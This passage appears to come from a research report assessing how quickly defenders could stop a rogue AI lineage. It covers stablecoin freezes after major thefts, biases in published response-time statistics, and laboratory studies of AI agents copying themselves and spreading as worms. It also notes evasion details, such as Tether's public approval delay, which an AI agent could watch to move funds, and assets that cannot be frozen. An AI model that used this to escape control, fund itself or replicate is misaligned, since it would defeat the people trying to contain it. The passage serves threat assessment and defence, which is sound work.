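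For a rogue AI lineage, evidence from individual cases is probably more relevant than total attack volumes. Booter attacks recovered because customers still wanted them and other sellers could provide them. If defenders removed every copy of a lineage, no competitor would have a reason to restore it. Totals would matter more if several lineages were competing for the same stolen keys and unpatched machines, because removing one could leave more for the others.

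## How fast stolen or illicit cryptocurrency is frozen

Like Emotet's operators, an AI agent that rents its own servers would probably find it harder to recover from losing its money than from losing a server. Companies can block some cryptocurrencies within an hour of a theft but can't block others, so the outcome depends on which cryptocurrency the thief or agent holds as well as on how fast anyone acts.

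### Who can stop the money

An exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency and holds it for customers, can freeze money in its accounts much as a bank can, but not money held elsewhere. In January 2024, thieves took $112 million in the currency XRP from a co-founder of the company Ripple. Binance, the largest exchange, froze $4.2 million of it within about a day, according to CryptoSlate's *Binance froze $4.2 million of XRP stolen in attack on Ripple co-founder*, but most of the rest was not on Binance.

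A stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens at any address. Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, and Circle issues USDC, the second largest. Each token runs on a contract, a program on the blockchain that records how much every address holds. Once the issuer adds an address to the contract's blacklist, the contract rejects any transfer of that address's tokens, even though the owner still has the key. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. AMLBot sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in companies worrying about freezes.

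Sanctions listings depend on companies to enforce them. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, publishes cryptocurrency addresses of people it has sanctioned, and American companies must refuse to deal with those people. A listing changes nothing on the blockchain, so the owner of a listed address can still send coins to anyone willing to take them. Since December 2023 Tether has had a policy of freezing wallets linked to OFAC's listings, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*. But OFAC's list of addresses is unlikely to be complete, as BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* points out, and an owner can create a new address in seconds.

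Bitcoin and ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) have no issuer that could blacklist an address. Ripple can freeze its dollar token, RLUSD, but not XRP, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). An exchange can still lock any coins that customers keep with it, and a few networks have emergency powers. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, took about $30 million out of a thief's wallet in October 2026, four hours after the theft.

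### A theft with a known alarm time

A blockchain records the time of every transfer and every freeze, so anyone can measure the time between a theft and a freeze, usually to within seconds. But requests to freeze money go by telephone, email or court order and leave no public record, so the blockchain doesn't show how quickly the issuer responded. An issuer that blocks an address six hours after a theft may have ignored requests for six hours or acted five minutes after the first one.

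The time of the alarm is public for the Binance theft of 29 October 2026. Thieves emptied the exchange's internet-connected wallets of about $6.36 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and took most of it in about 20 minutes. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security collective SEAL, contacted Tether at 4:38 p.m. in New York (20:38 UTC). The freeze times in the table come from TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, as reported by Novaknown.

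| Clock starts (UTC) | Tether's first freeze, 21:01 | Circle's first freeze, 21:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves begin the main theft, 20:05 | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Main sweep of the wallets, 20:24 | 37 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Monahan alerts Tether, 20:38 | 23 minutes | Not known |

Most of the theft was over before Monahan's alert. The thieves knew which tokens were at risk of being frozen. They sold about 325 million USDT for ether at a price more than 10% worse than the market price, and borrowed ether against another 60 million. They had sold 48 million RLUSD by the time Ripple froze the token at 22:01.

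Published totals for Tether's freeze range from $975 million to more than $1.5 billion, and *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) does not resolve the difference. Judging by TRM's log, the lower figure seems to cover only the first wallet and the higher one to include wallets that Tether froze later.

TRM's Ari Redbord estimates that companies blocked about $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Later freezes added little, and five days after the theft Binance put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what it had lost. Most of the rest was in assets that nobody can freeze. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, puts the thieves' holdings of such assets at $3.33 billion.

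This was probably close to the best that issuers can do, because the theft was enormous and specialists were watching the addresses as the money moved. An AI agent spending a few hundred dollars a month on servers would attract much less attention. Tether sometimes freezes small sums, as in July 2025, when it froze $85,877 after an exchange customer reported a hack. But someone still has to connect the address to the harm and tell the issuer.

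### Bybit and Drift

Circle had acted much more slowly in two earlier thefts. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, said Tether froze USDT linked to the theft within hours, while Circle took more than 24 hours to blacklist an address. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, called ZachXBT's claims "not accurate at all" and said Circle acts on direct requests from law enforcement, according to Baird's *Circle’s slow response to freeze Bybit hack funds fuels ‘bad actor’ accusations*.

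Both accounts could be true. ZachXBT was counting from the theft, and if the authorities contacted Circle only after 23 hours, Circle may have taken only an hour to act. The delay also mattered less because the thieves had taken mostly Ethereum tokens, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*. Weeks later, companies had frozen only about $43 million, or 3% of the total. The share frozen in the Binance case was much higher mainly because of the kinds of token stolen, as Novaknown argues, so the two percentages are weak evidence of whether issuers had become faster.

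The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, is a better test of Circle because most of the money passed through USDC. The thieves created a wallet eight days before the theft and received a small test payment from Drift, according to Value The Markets' *Drift Protocol Exploit Linked to North Korean Hackers*. On 1 April 2026 they used an administrator's stolen key to raise Drift's withdrawal limits, then took about $285 million. Only $51.6 million of this was USDC, Unchained (2026) reports.

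The thieves then exchanged most of the other tokens for USDC. Over about six hours, they sent more than $230 million of it from Solana to Ethereum in over 100 transactions, according to ZachXBT's analysis in The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*. They used Circle's Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol, which destroys USDC on one blockchain and issues the same amount on another. Circle froze none of the funds, although the transfers took place during American business hours, as BlockEden.xyz (2026) notes.

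Once the funds were on Ethereum, the thieves used them to buy ether, which Circle could not have frozen. They ended up with 130,262 ether, worth about $267 million, according to COIN360.

Circle's first freeze in the Binance case came 59 minutes after the main theft began. If Circle had acted as quickly for Drift, and the thieves had spread their transfers evenly over the six hours, it could still have frozen about $190 million. The actual amount would probably have been smaller, because the thieves could have switched to another token after the first freeze. They had bought most of the USDC themselves, either because they did not expect Circle to act or because USDC, the dominant stablecoin on Solana, was the easiest way to move money off that network.

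It is unclear why Circle was so much faster in October. It said it had acted "in coordination with law enforcement", but the publicly known court action came weeks later. This included an Abu Dhabi court's order that Circle and 17 other firms keep the stolen tokens frozen (CoinLab, *Abu Dhabi court*, 2026). On 23 November, the US Justice Department filed a case to take ownership of more than $1.1 billion in frozen USDC (Stone, *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers*, 2026).

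The authorities may have quickly given Circle an unpublished instruction, or Circle may have relaxed its standards after the criticism over Drift. If the authorities did instruct Circle within an hour, waiting for them does not have to take six hours, and much of the delay in April may have been the time it took someone to ask.

### Tether's approval gap

Tether's freezes are delayed because several people must approve each one through a multi-signature wallet. The first approval appears on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect, so the target may learn of the freeze in time to move the money.

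AMLBot estimates that wallet owners have withdrawn about $78 million since 2017 in the gaps between the start of Tether's approval process and the freeze. This is small compared with the billions Tether has frozen, but it leaves out everything that thieves moved before Tether heard about them. An AI agent could exploit the gap more reliably than a person, because a simple program can monitor Tether's approval wallet continuously.

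Tether confirmed the delay and defended it as a reasonable tradeoff for protecting a system worth more than $100 billion. Requiring several approvals prevents any one person, such as a corrupt employee or someone with a stolen key, from freezing a legitimate customer's funds.

That is a good reason to require several approvals, but not to make the first one public. Signatories could approve a freeze privately and publish only the finished instruction. Getting several approvals can also be quick, as Tether's response to Monahan's alert shows.

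### What freezing totals leave out

AMLBot's figures for 2023 to 2025 make Tether look far more active than Circle. The averages in the table are calculated from its totals.

| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted addresses | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Average per address | $453,000 | $293,000 |

Tether froze about 30 times as much money at about 20 times as many addresses. AMLBot says both ratios are about 30, which does not match its own count of addresses. The totals appear to be the balances in blacklisted addresses on 7 October 2025. If so, they leave out tokens that Tether had already destroyed and may include freezes from before 2023.

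These totals don't measure how quickly issuers freeze money. A freeze adds the same amount whether it comes ten minutes or a year after the crime, and money that escapes isn't counted. The totals also depend on how much crime uses each token. USDT's total value was $185 billion in April 2026, compared with $78 billion for USDC, and AMLBot has found that criminals handle a larger share of USDT. A single case can also change the figures substantially. On the night of the Binance theft, Circle froze more than seven times as much as AMLBot had counted for all of 2023 to 2025.

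Tether adds addresses to its blacklist almost continuously, while Circle adds them in occasional batches, which is consistent with waiting for court orders. Tether's pace has stayed high. BlockSec, which sells tools for avoiding freezes, counted 962 addresses added to Tether's blacklist in the 30 days to 8 April 2026, or about 32 a day.

### Thieves against sanctions officials

Thieves usually take longer to hide money than to steal it. The Bybit thieves laundered more than $400 million, over a quarter of what they had taken, in about a week. COIN360 reports that the security company CertiK found 86% of the money in one major North Korean case had been laundered within a month. The Drift thieves converted most of their money into ether on the first day, but ether can still be traced on a public blockchain, and an exchange could freeze it if they deposited it there.

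Sanctions listings are slower. In 2022 OFAC listed an address holding money stolen from Ronin, a blockchain used for online games, 22 days after the theft and 16 days after Ronin's staff noticed it. This was quick for a government decision, because the listing followed a single famous theft with an obvious address. Officials rarely announce when an investigation began, so the time from investigation to listing is usually unknown.

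Huione, a Cambodian financial group accused of laundering money for scammers, shows how long it can take to freeze a business's funds. Tether froze $29.6 million linked to Huione in July 2024, but the US Treasury did not name the group a money-laundering concern until May 2025. Treasury uses this designation, like the separate OFAC listing, to tell banks to keep away. The exchange OKX told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that it had restricted related accounts before the designation. Huione kept using USDT, Tether's stablecoin, afterwards and moved at least $1.4 billion in it altogether, according to ICIJ.

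Sanctioning a crypto address is more useful against a business that keeps using known addresses than against a thief who keeps moving funds to new ones. It works best when the stablecoin's issuer freezes the funds at the same time. In April 2026, for example, Tether froze more than $344 million in coordination with OFAC and US law enforcement. An AI lineage that kept changing its addresses would be more like the thief, unless it depended on one supplier that officials could sanction.

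### Fast or lawful

Circle set out its case for waiting nine days after the Drift theft. In *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), Circle says it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. The rule is meant to protect every holder from a private company taking their money on its own judgment, which it might do arbitrarily or for political reasons. Allaire has called acting alone a "moral quandary" (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*).

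Circle accepts that the law is too slow. At a conference in Seoul, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, asked for a "safe harbour", a rule that would let issuers act quickly against theft without being liable for honest mistakes, according to Bankless. Tether, another issuer, was sued after it froze about $44.7 million in April 2025 at the request of Bulgarian police. The plaintiff, a Texas company, argued that Tether had not followed the proper international procedure.

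Critics reply that getting a court order takes far longer than transferring the money. Scott Simons, a police detective in Wisconsin, told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle refused a police request or an order came too late. But Circle complied immediately in August 2025 when a Wisconsin court ordered it to freeze about 381,000 USDC stolen from a scam victim. The money was still in the suspect's wallet when the order arrived.

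Circle also has more freedom to freeze funds than its public statements imply. Its written policy allows a freeze without an order when inaction would threaten the security of its network, and its terms let it block addresses it suspects of illegal activity. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) finds that the terms are much broader than the policy. ZachXBT alleges that Circle was too slow in 15 cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million. He chose the cases to make that point, so they do not show how often Circle is slow.

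Some of the other criticism of Circle is weaker. New York prosecutors argue that Circle profits from frozen tokens because it keeps earning interest on the dollars behind them. That might explain reluctance to return the money, but it would also give Circle a reason to freeze tokens sooner. Tether also gained from the comparison with Circle. It put up $127.5 million to help Drift recover, and Drift agreed to use USDT instead of USDC when it reopens.

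Legal orders do not prevent mistakes either. On 23 March 2026, nine days before the Drift theft, Circle froze 16 wallets because of a sealed US civil case. The wallets belonged to exchanges, casinos and currency-trading services that, according to ZachXBT, had no apparent connection to each other. BlockEden.xyz reports that Circle later unfroze five of them. The owners could not easily contest the reasons for the freezes because the case was sealed. Nobody has shown that the other 11 freezes were wrong, but five reversals out of 16 is a poor record for a process defended mainly as a way to protect innocent holders.

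Tether's error rate is harder to judge. Tether has unfrozen only 3.6% of the addresses it has blacklisted, according to EMM Legal, a law firm that represents people trying to recover frozen funds. The low share could mean that Tether makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. Its mistakes may also be permanent, because in 2025 it destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen.

The best compromise is probably a short freeze that an issuer can impose immediately and must lift unless a court confirms it within a few days. A wrongly frozen business would then lose access to its money for days instead of months, and thieves would not have the hours that the Drift thieves used. This would help less against an AI agent that earned its money by selling ordinary services, because there might be no victim to report a theft and no crime on which a court could base an order.

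## Why published response times mislead

Even a correctly calculated response time can misrepresent how long defenders take. The data may leave out slow cases, or the measurement may start long after the harm does. Most such problems make defenders look faster than they are, but a few make them look slower, so adding a safety margin to a published figure does not reliably correct it.

### Flaws that are still open

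Suppose a company finds 100 flaws on the same day and tracks them for 90 days. It closes 20 on day 5, 14 on day 10, 16 on day 40 and 10 on day 90, which leaves 40 open. The median for the 60 closed flaws is at about the 30th closure, on day 10. The median for all 100 is at about the 50th closure, on day 40. Counting only closed flaws makes the company look four times as fast as it is.

Security companies often count only the flaws that were fixed, as Qualys did for its 9-day median. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability* also leaves out unfixed flaws, saying they can "skew" the results. Cobalt, which sells security tests, criticises the practice in *Half life tells the whole remediation story*, pointing out that the mean time to resolve a finding ignores the 52% of findings that nobody ever fixes.

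The same problem can distort a comparison between two groups. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) gives a median removal time of 403 minutes for phishing addresses whose reports got a reply from an organisation, and 1,172 minutes for the others. The second figure apparently leaves out addresses that never went offline, and 31% of all the reported addresses were still active after a week, so the true gap is probably wider.

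In the invented example, the 50th closure gives the right median only because the company watched every flaw for at least 40 days. In practice, scanners find flaws on different dates, and some of the open ones may be only a week old. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses each case for as long as someone observed it:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_k / n_k), multiplied over every closing time t_k up to t.

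Here S(t) is the estimated share of flaws still open after time t, d_k is the number closed at time t_k, and n_k is the number open and under observation just before t_k. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies this formula to the time Linux developers take to fix flaws.

The table uses the same 60 closures, but this time the company found the flaws on different dates. When observation ends, 10 of the 40 open flaws are 5 to 10 days old, 16 are 10 to 40 days old, 4 are 40 to 90 days old, and 10 are more than 90 days old.

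| Day | Open and under observation | Closed that day | Share of these left open | Estimated share of all flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 70 | 14 | 80% | 80% × 80% = 64% |
| 40 | 40 | 16 | 60% | 64% × 60% = 38% |
| 90 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 38% × 50% = 19% |

The 10 youngest flaws count in the first row but not in the second, because nobody knows yet whether they will still be open on day 10. The median is the time at which the curve first drops to 50% (*Original Sin of npm*, 2026), so it is day 40 again.

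Counting all 40 open flaws as if they had stayed open for the full 90 days would put the share still open at 40% instead of 19%. This error makes defenders look slower than they are, and it probably affects the end of the Qualys survival curve.

The mean is harder to estimate because the curve never reaches zero, and the last flaws could stay open for months or years. The area under the curve up to day 90 shows that the mean is at least 47 days, compared with 30 days for the closed flaws alone. A minimum can still help in judging a self-copying AI agent, because if even the shortest possible mean life lets each copy start more than one successor, the number of copies will grow.

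The research firm Cyentia Institute compared these methods on a sample of 1,000 real flaws, of which 250 were still open. The closed flaws took a median of 20 days and a mean of 70 days to close. Counting the open flaws as closed on the last day of observation raised the mean to 108 days, which is still too low. On the Kaplan–Meier curve, about 36% of flaws were still open after three months.

Other real data are close to the invented example. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* reports that 40% of the flaws it observed were still open and that a survival analysis of 12 firms gave a median of 90 days.

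A Kaplan–Meier survival curve is based on the assumption that flaws which drop out of observation would have been closed at the same rate as the rest. Qualys excluded records marked as ignored, disabled or deleted, to focus on findings that people could act on. Many of the excluded records probably concerned retired machines or harmless findings. But if owners also marked flaws as ignored because they could not fix them, even a survival curve would make those owners look faster than they were.

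### A census finds the slowest cases

Suppose two malicious sites open every day, one that lasts one day and one that lasts nine. A census on any day would include one short-lived site and nine long-lived ones. The mean lifetime of those ten sites is (1 × 1 + 9 × 9) / 10 = 8.2 days, but the mean for all the sites that open is 5 days.

This is called length bias. A site's chance of appearing in the census is proportional to how long it lasts. If μ is the true mean and σ² is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the census gives a mean of μ + σ²/μ. In the example, this is 5 + 16/5 = 8.2. The error grows with the variance, so it can be large for response times, which often include a few very slow cases.

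Length bias, the overcounting of cases that last longer, makes defenders look slower than they are. It affects GitGuardian's and Truffle Security's samples of leaked keys that still work. The DNS Research Federation's repeated counting of the same domain names has a similar effect.

Researchers can avoid bias towards long-lived sites by following every site that opens in a given week until it closes, as long as they find new sites quickly. A scan that runs once a day will miss most sites that last only an hour, so even a study of new sites can over-represent those that took longer to close.

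### Cases that never enter the data

Response times can be measured only for attacks that someone has detected, and lists of known attacks are far from complete. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 public malware blocklists together captured less than 20% of the websites they were supposed to detect. They also cite a comparison of 25 blocklists in which more than 99% of the entries appeared on only one list. Two studies of takedown times that use different lists may therefore have almost no sites in common.

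A study's conclusions can also depend on which list of malware sites it uses. Noroozian (2020), in *Evaluating Hosting Provider Security Through Abuse Data and the Creation of Metrics*, fitted one model of clean-up times to malware sites from both Google's list and Spamhaus's. Most characteristics of hosting companies had similar effects on clean-up times in the two datasets, but three had significantly different effects.

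Breach statistics also leave out attacks that defenders blocked or nobody noticed. According to an appendix to Verizon's 2026 breach report, a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, and a contributor had a sufficiently detailed record.

| What enters the data | What is missing | How defenders probably look |
|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Attacks that nobody noticed | Too fast |
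| Successful breaches | Attacks that defenders stopped at once | Too slow |
| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Exploited flaws without an official warning | Too fast |
| Customers of security companies | Organisations that have never bought a scanner | Too fast |
| Completed botnet takedowns | Operations that police abandoned | Too fast |

The directions in the table are judgments, because the missing cases are hard to measure. For example, organisations without a scanner might include many small firms whose few laptops update automatically.

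### When the clock starts and stops

Attackers were exploiting a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before it was publicly disclosed. The average organisation took another 137 days after that to patch it, according to Qualys. A response time measured from disclosure therefore leaves out 110 of the 247 days of exposure. The 247-day figure is the better measure of exposure, but it would be unfair to judge the machines' owners by it, because they did not know about the flaw until it was disclosed.

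The undetected period can be much longer than the response. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains. Those that criminals had registered themselves went undetected for a median of 16.3 days and a mean of 206 days. Across all the phishing domains, the average time from detection to disappearance was 11.5 days. Some of the undetected time was probably harmless, because criminals may hold a domain for months before using it.

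This period also varied by target, with a median of 1.4 days for names imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. A comparison that started at detection would leave out this difference.

The detection date depends on which blocklist is used. Most of the other blocklists in the study added a domain a median of two to four days after the industry list that the researchers used as their starting point. Many phishing sites are gone within hours, so if a slower list had a similar delay for them, most would be offline before measurement began.

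Another difficulty is that some cases began before observation did, so their starting dates are unknown. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) tried several ways of handling such cases, and the choice changed the estimated lifetime of a fault by up to about a year.

Response times can also mislead when the count starts too early. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) measures the age of flaws in shared Java software from the first release that contained them, which may be long before anyone knew about them. This measures exposure correctly but makes the people who write patches look slower than they were.

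The recorded end time can be just as unreliable. Researchers often treat a site's removal from a blocklist as the time it was cleaned up. But Noroozian notes that Google automatically rescans a listed site only after 14 days, unless the owner asks for an earlier check. An owner who removes the malware on day 2 and doesn't ask may appear to have taken 14 days. Spamhaus drops some entries when they expire, which can make an infected site look clean.

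These habits can distort comparisons between companies. In Noroozian's data from Google, about 55% of incidents at one large host seemed to end all at once on day 60, compared with about 25% at another. Both hosts had a median of 60 days, although their clean-up curves were quite different. Of the 187 hosts with at least 50 incidents, 177 changed position in Noroozian's ranking after day 60.

Clean-up times also depend on what attackers do. Noroozian modelled 154,052 incidents from Spamhaus's list. The hosting company's characteristics and the site's popularity explained 33% of the variation in clean-up times. Adding the type of abuse, and whether attackers had hacked the domain or registered it themselves, raised this to 59%. Part of the increase may arise because Spamhaus seems to have checked the attackers' own domains irregularly. Still, a host with many hacked websites could look faster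 than an equally diligent one with many botnet operators.

### What counts as one case

Suppose a hacked website has three malicious pages. The first is up on days 1 to 4, the second on days 3 to 6, and the third on days 5 to 8. Each page lasts four days, but the website is dangerous for eight. Measuring each page separately makes the defender look twice as fast as measuring the whole website.

Counting in small units usually makes defenders look faster in patching data too, as with Qualys's figure of 9 days against Verizon's 43. Verizon weights the records in some of its data so that every organisation counts equally and large companies don't dominate.

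Research on scams shows an even larger difference. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found that domains used in text-message scams lasted a median of 118 days. The paper cites another study with a median of 0.53 hours, which is more than 5,000 times shorter. The two studies probably timed different things, because defenders' speed could not plausibly differ that much and a domain name can stay active long after the page that used it is gone.

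Researchers face a similar choice when a site is reinfected. If malware is on a site on days 1 to 3 and again on days 5 to 9, they can count one problem lasting nine days or two clean-ups taking three and five days. Noroozian treated a domain's return to a list as a new incident, while the Maven study ignored flaws that reappeared after a fix. Both choices make defenders look faster. They would also hide the failure if an AI agent kept returning to the same machine through an unpatched flaw.

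### Commercial interests and unpublished figures

Security companies produce many of the available figures, and they benefit when ordinary defenders look slow. When hosting companies and registrars report their own response times, they have an incentive to look fast.

A company's commercial interest in a figure is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it wrong. Qualys published enough detail for outsiders to find the probable error in its survival curve. When a company publishes only an average, its figures are harder to check, whatever its incentives.

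Hardly any large cloud provider publishes how long its abuse desk takes to shut down a malicious server. Some European hosts now publish a median response time for all the notices they receive, but copyright complaints can make up most of those notices, so the median is a poor guide to how quickly a host would shut down an AI agent's server.

Refusals are even harder to find. Suppose a stablecoin issuer receives ten requests to freeze money, grants five within an hour and refuses the other five. It could truthfully report a median response time of an hour or less, even though half the requests failed. The blockchain would show only the five freezes. Outsiders know the Dutch hosting company's 2.6% notification rate only because investigators seized its records.

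Police agencies rarely announce abandoned or failed operations. If investigators complete six takedowns after two years each and give up on four others after five years, the public record will show six takedowns and a preparation time of two years. Anyone planning an operation against an AI lineage would also need to know about the four abandoned attempts.

These omissions mostly make defenders look faster and more successful than they are. But some quick responses are missing too, because a cloud company that shuts down a malicious server within minutes has little reason to announce it.

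### A checklist for new figures

1. What event starts the clock, and how long could the harm have lasted before then?
2. What event stops the clock, and did a defender cause it?
3. How many cases were still open when observation ended, and does the figure include them?
4. Did the researchers follow new cases from the beginning, or count whatever was open on a given day?
5. Is one case a page, a machine, a flaw or a whole organisation?
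6. If the problem comes back, does the original case continue or does a new one begin?
7. Which attacks, requests or operations could never have entered the data?
8. Who published the figure, and would they benefit if defenders looked fast or slow?

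## How fast AI agents have copied themselves and adapted

There are far fewer figures on the speed of AI agents than on the speed of defenders, and they need the same checks. Most come from laboratory tests of whether an agent could copy itself. The researchers usually set a time limit and counted successes, which shows roughly how reliable copying is but not how long it takes.

Copying means starting a second working version of the agent, usually on another machine. Changing tactics means trying something different after a failure, which an agent can do without copying itself. A change is inherited if a new copy starts with something that an earlier copy learned. An attacker can be good at one of these and bad at another. In 2017, the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days, but it always used the same flaw, so a patch for that flaw stopped it.

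### Copies on one server

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI models to copy themselves. Each model ran as an agent in a container, a sealed-off part of a server. Using login details supplied by the researchers, the agent had to transfer its program and weights to a second container on the same server, install missing software and start a copy that could answer messages without help from the original.

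Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Mistral Large and a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) succeeded in 70% of trials. A version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 30%. These rates are rough estimates because ten trials is a small sample, and a model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about a quarter.

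Pan and colleagues report how many steps the models took, but not how many minutes. They stopped each trial after two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and after 40 minutes for smaller ones, mainly to allow time for transferring the files. Every successful copy therefore finished within these limits. Trials that ran out of time counted as failures, so some of the failures may have been agents that would have succeeded with more time.

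The Fudan result seems to conflict with RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues. They found that five leading models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they completed many of the separate steps. Pan and colleagues argue that earlier tests by AI companies failed to bring out what models could do. But the Fudan task was also easier in some ways. RepliBench covers obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights and staying on a machine for long periods, whereas the Fudan agents already had their weights and a machine to run on, and only had to keep the copy running long enough to answer a greeting.

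Both sets of results are also old. The newest models in the Fudan study date from January 2025. Success rates have since risen quickly in the tests described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Within 12 months they went from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

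### Seven days with an AI worm

The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* had to break into each machine before copying itself. The researchers ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. The worm used a freely available model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4, or about one new copy every eight hours over the week. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, so a generation took at most about 33 hours on average. Both times are averages over the full week, but the worm spread faster early on than later, when mostly difficult machines remained.

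The number of copies rose roughly in a straight line at first. Growth would have accelerated if each copy had found new victims as fast as the first one did. The network's small size may explain why it didn't, since copies soon ran short of easy targets and avoided attacking the same machine twice. The test therefore gives little idea of how fast the worm would spread on a large network.

Other conditions made the worm's task easier than it would be in a real attack. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none ran software to detect or block intruders. The researchers had also built tools that handled much of the copying, because the model kept making mistakes when it wrote the commands itself. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

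The main runs also did not test whether a copy could support itself. The researchers had only 30 suitable processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so they put these in a shared pool outside the test network. Each copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine, which was connected to the pool. The researchers designed the worm to have no single point of failure, but in these runs every copy depended on that first machine. They acknowledge that the spreading times may therefore be optimistic.

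In a separate test of the missing step, the agent had administrator access to machines with their own processors. It set up a model there and started a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Starting a copy without its own model worked in 30 of 32. So the worm can probably carry its model with it, but less reliably, and the main runs did not measure how fast.

### Small models and cheap devices

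A lineage that needs data-centre processors can run in only a limited number of places. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic looked at whether it could use household devices instead. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), they reported that a model with 9 billion parameters had got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Getting a model running is often the hardest part of copying, because different machines need different software.

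*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test on a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. An AI agent had to find the machines, copy files to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only freely available model to complete every step. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence.

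The fifth trial reached seven machines, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that GLM-5.2 was installing a separate 8-billion-parameter model rather than a copy of itself. Small models could not complete the process, so the installed model probably could not have continued the spread alone.

Critics similarly object that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, added that Anthropic's testing software launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

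These are good objections to calling the result self-replication. They matter less to Anthropic's forecast, which depends on how quickly small models improve. Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. The worm experiment also covers the break-ins that Anthropic left out, although with a model that needs a much more powerful machine.

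Zhou and Freeman estimate that a lineage of small models would take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days and met no resistance, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. Their estimate is a projection, because no small model completed the process in their tests.

Another of their experiments shows why growth might be slow. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to 华尔街见闻. At that speed, an agent would take about seven hours to produce 10,000 tokens, and it might need that many to install a single copy. The researchers installed the model on the boxes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can take over such devices.

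The size of the model also affects copying time. Nolan reports estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some leading models. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would take about 11 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while a model with 8 billion parameters would take about a minute. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. The smaller model, however, is more likely to fail at the other steps.

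The table sets out what the main tests measured.

| Test | What spread | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | An agent with its own model | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once | Under 2 hours, or under 40 minutes for smaller models |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, main runs | An agent that used a shared pool of models | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines on average | One copy every 8 hours on average |
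| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, separate test | An agent with its own model | 22 of 32 attempts | Not established |
| Zhou and Freeman, network test | A small model that GLM-5.2 installed | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials | Not established |

### Changing tactics during a task

All of these agents met obstacles and tried to get around them. In the Fudan tests, the better models overcame most of theirs, such as missing software or failed commands. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, overcame about 90%. When the researchers made copying harder by removing software, blocking network connections or filling up the disk, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still copied itself. The researchers again counted steps instead of minutes.

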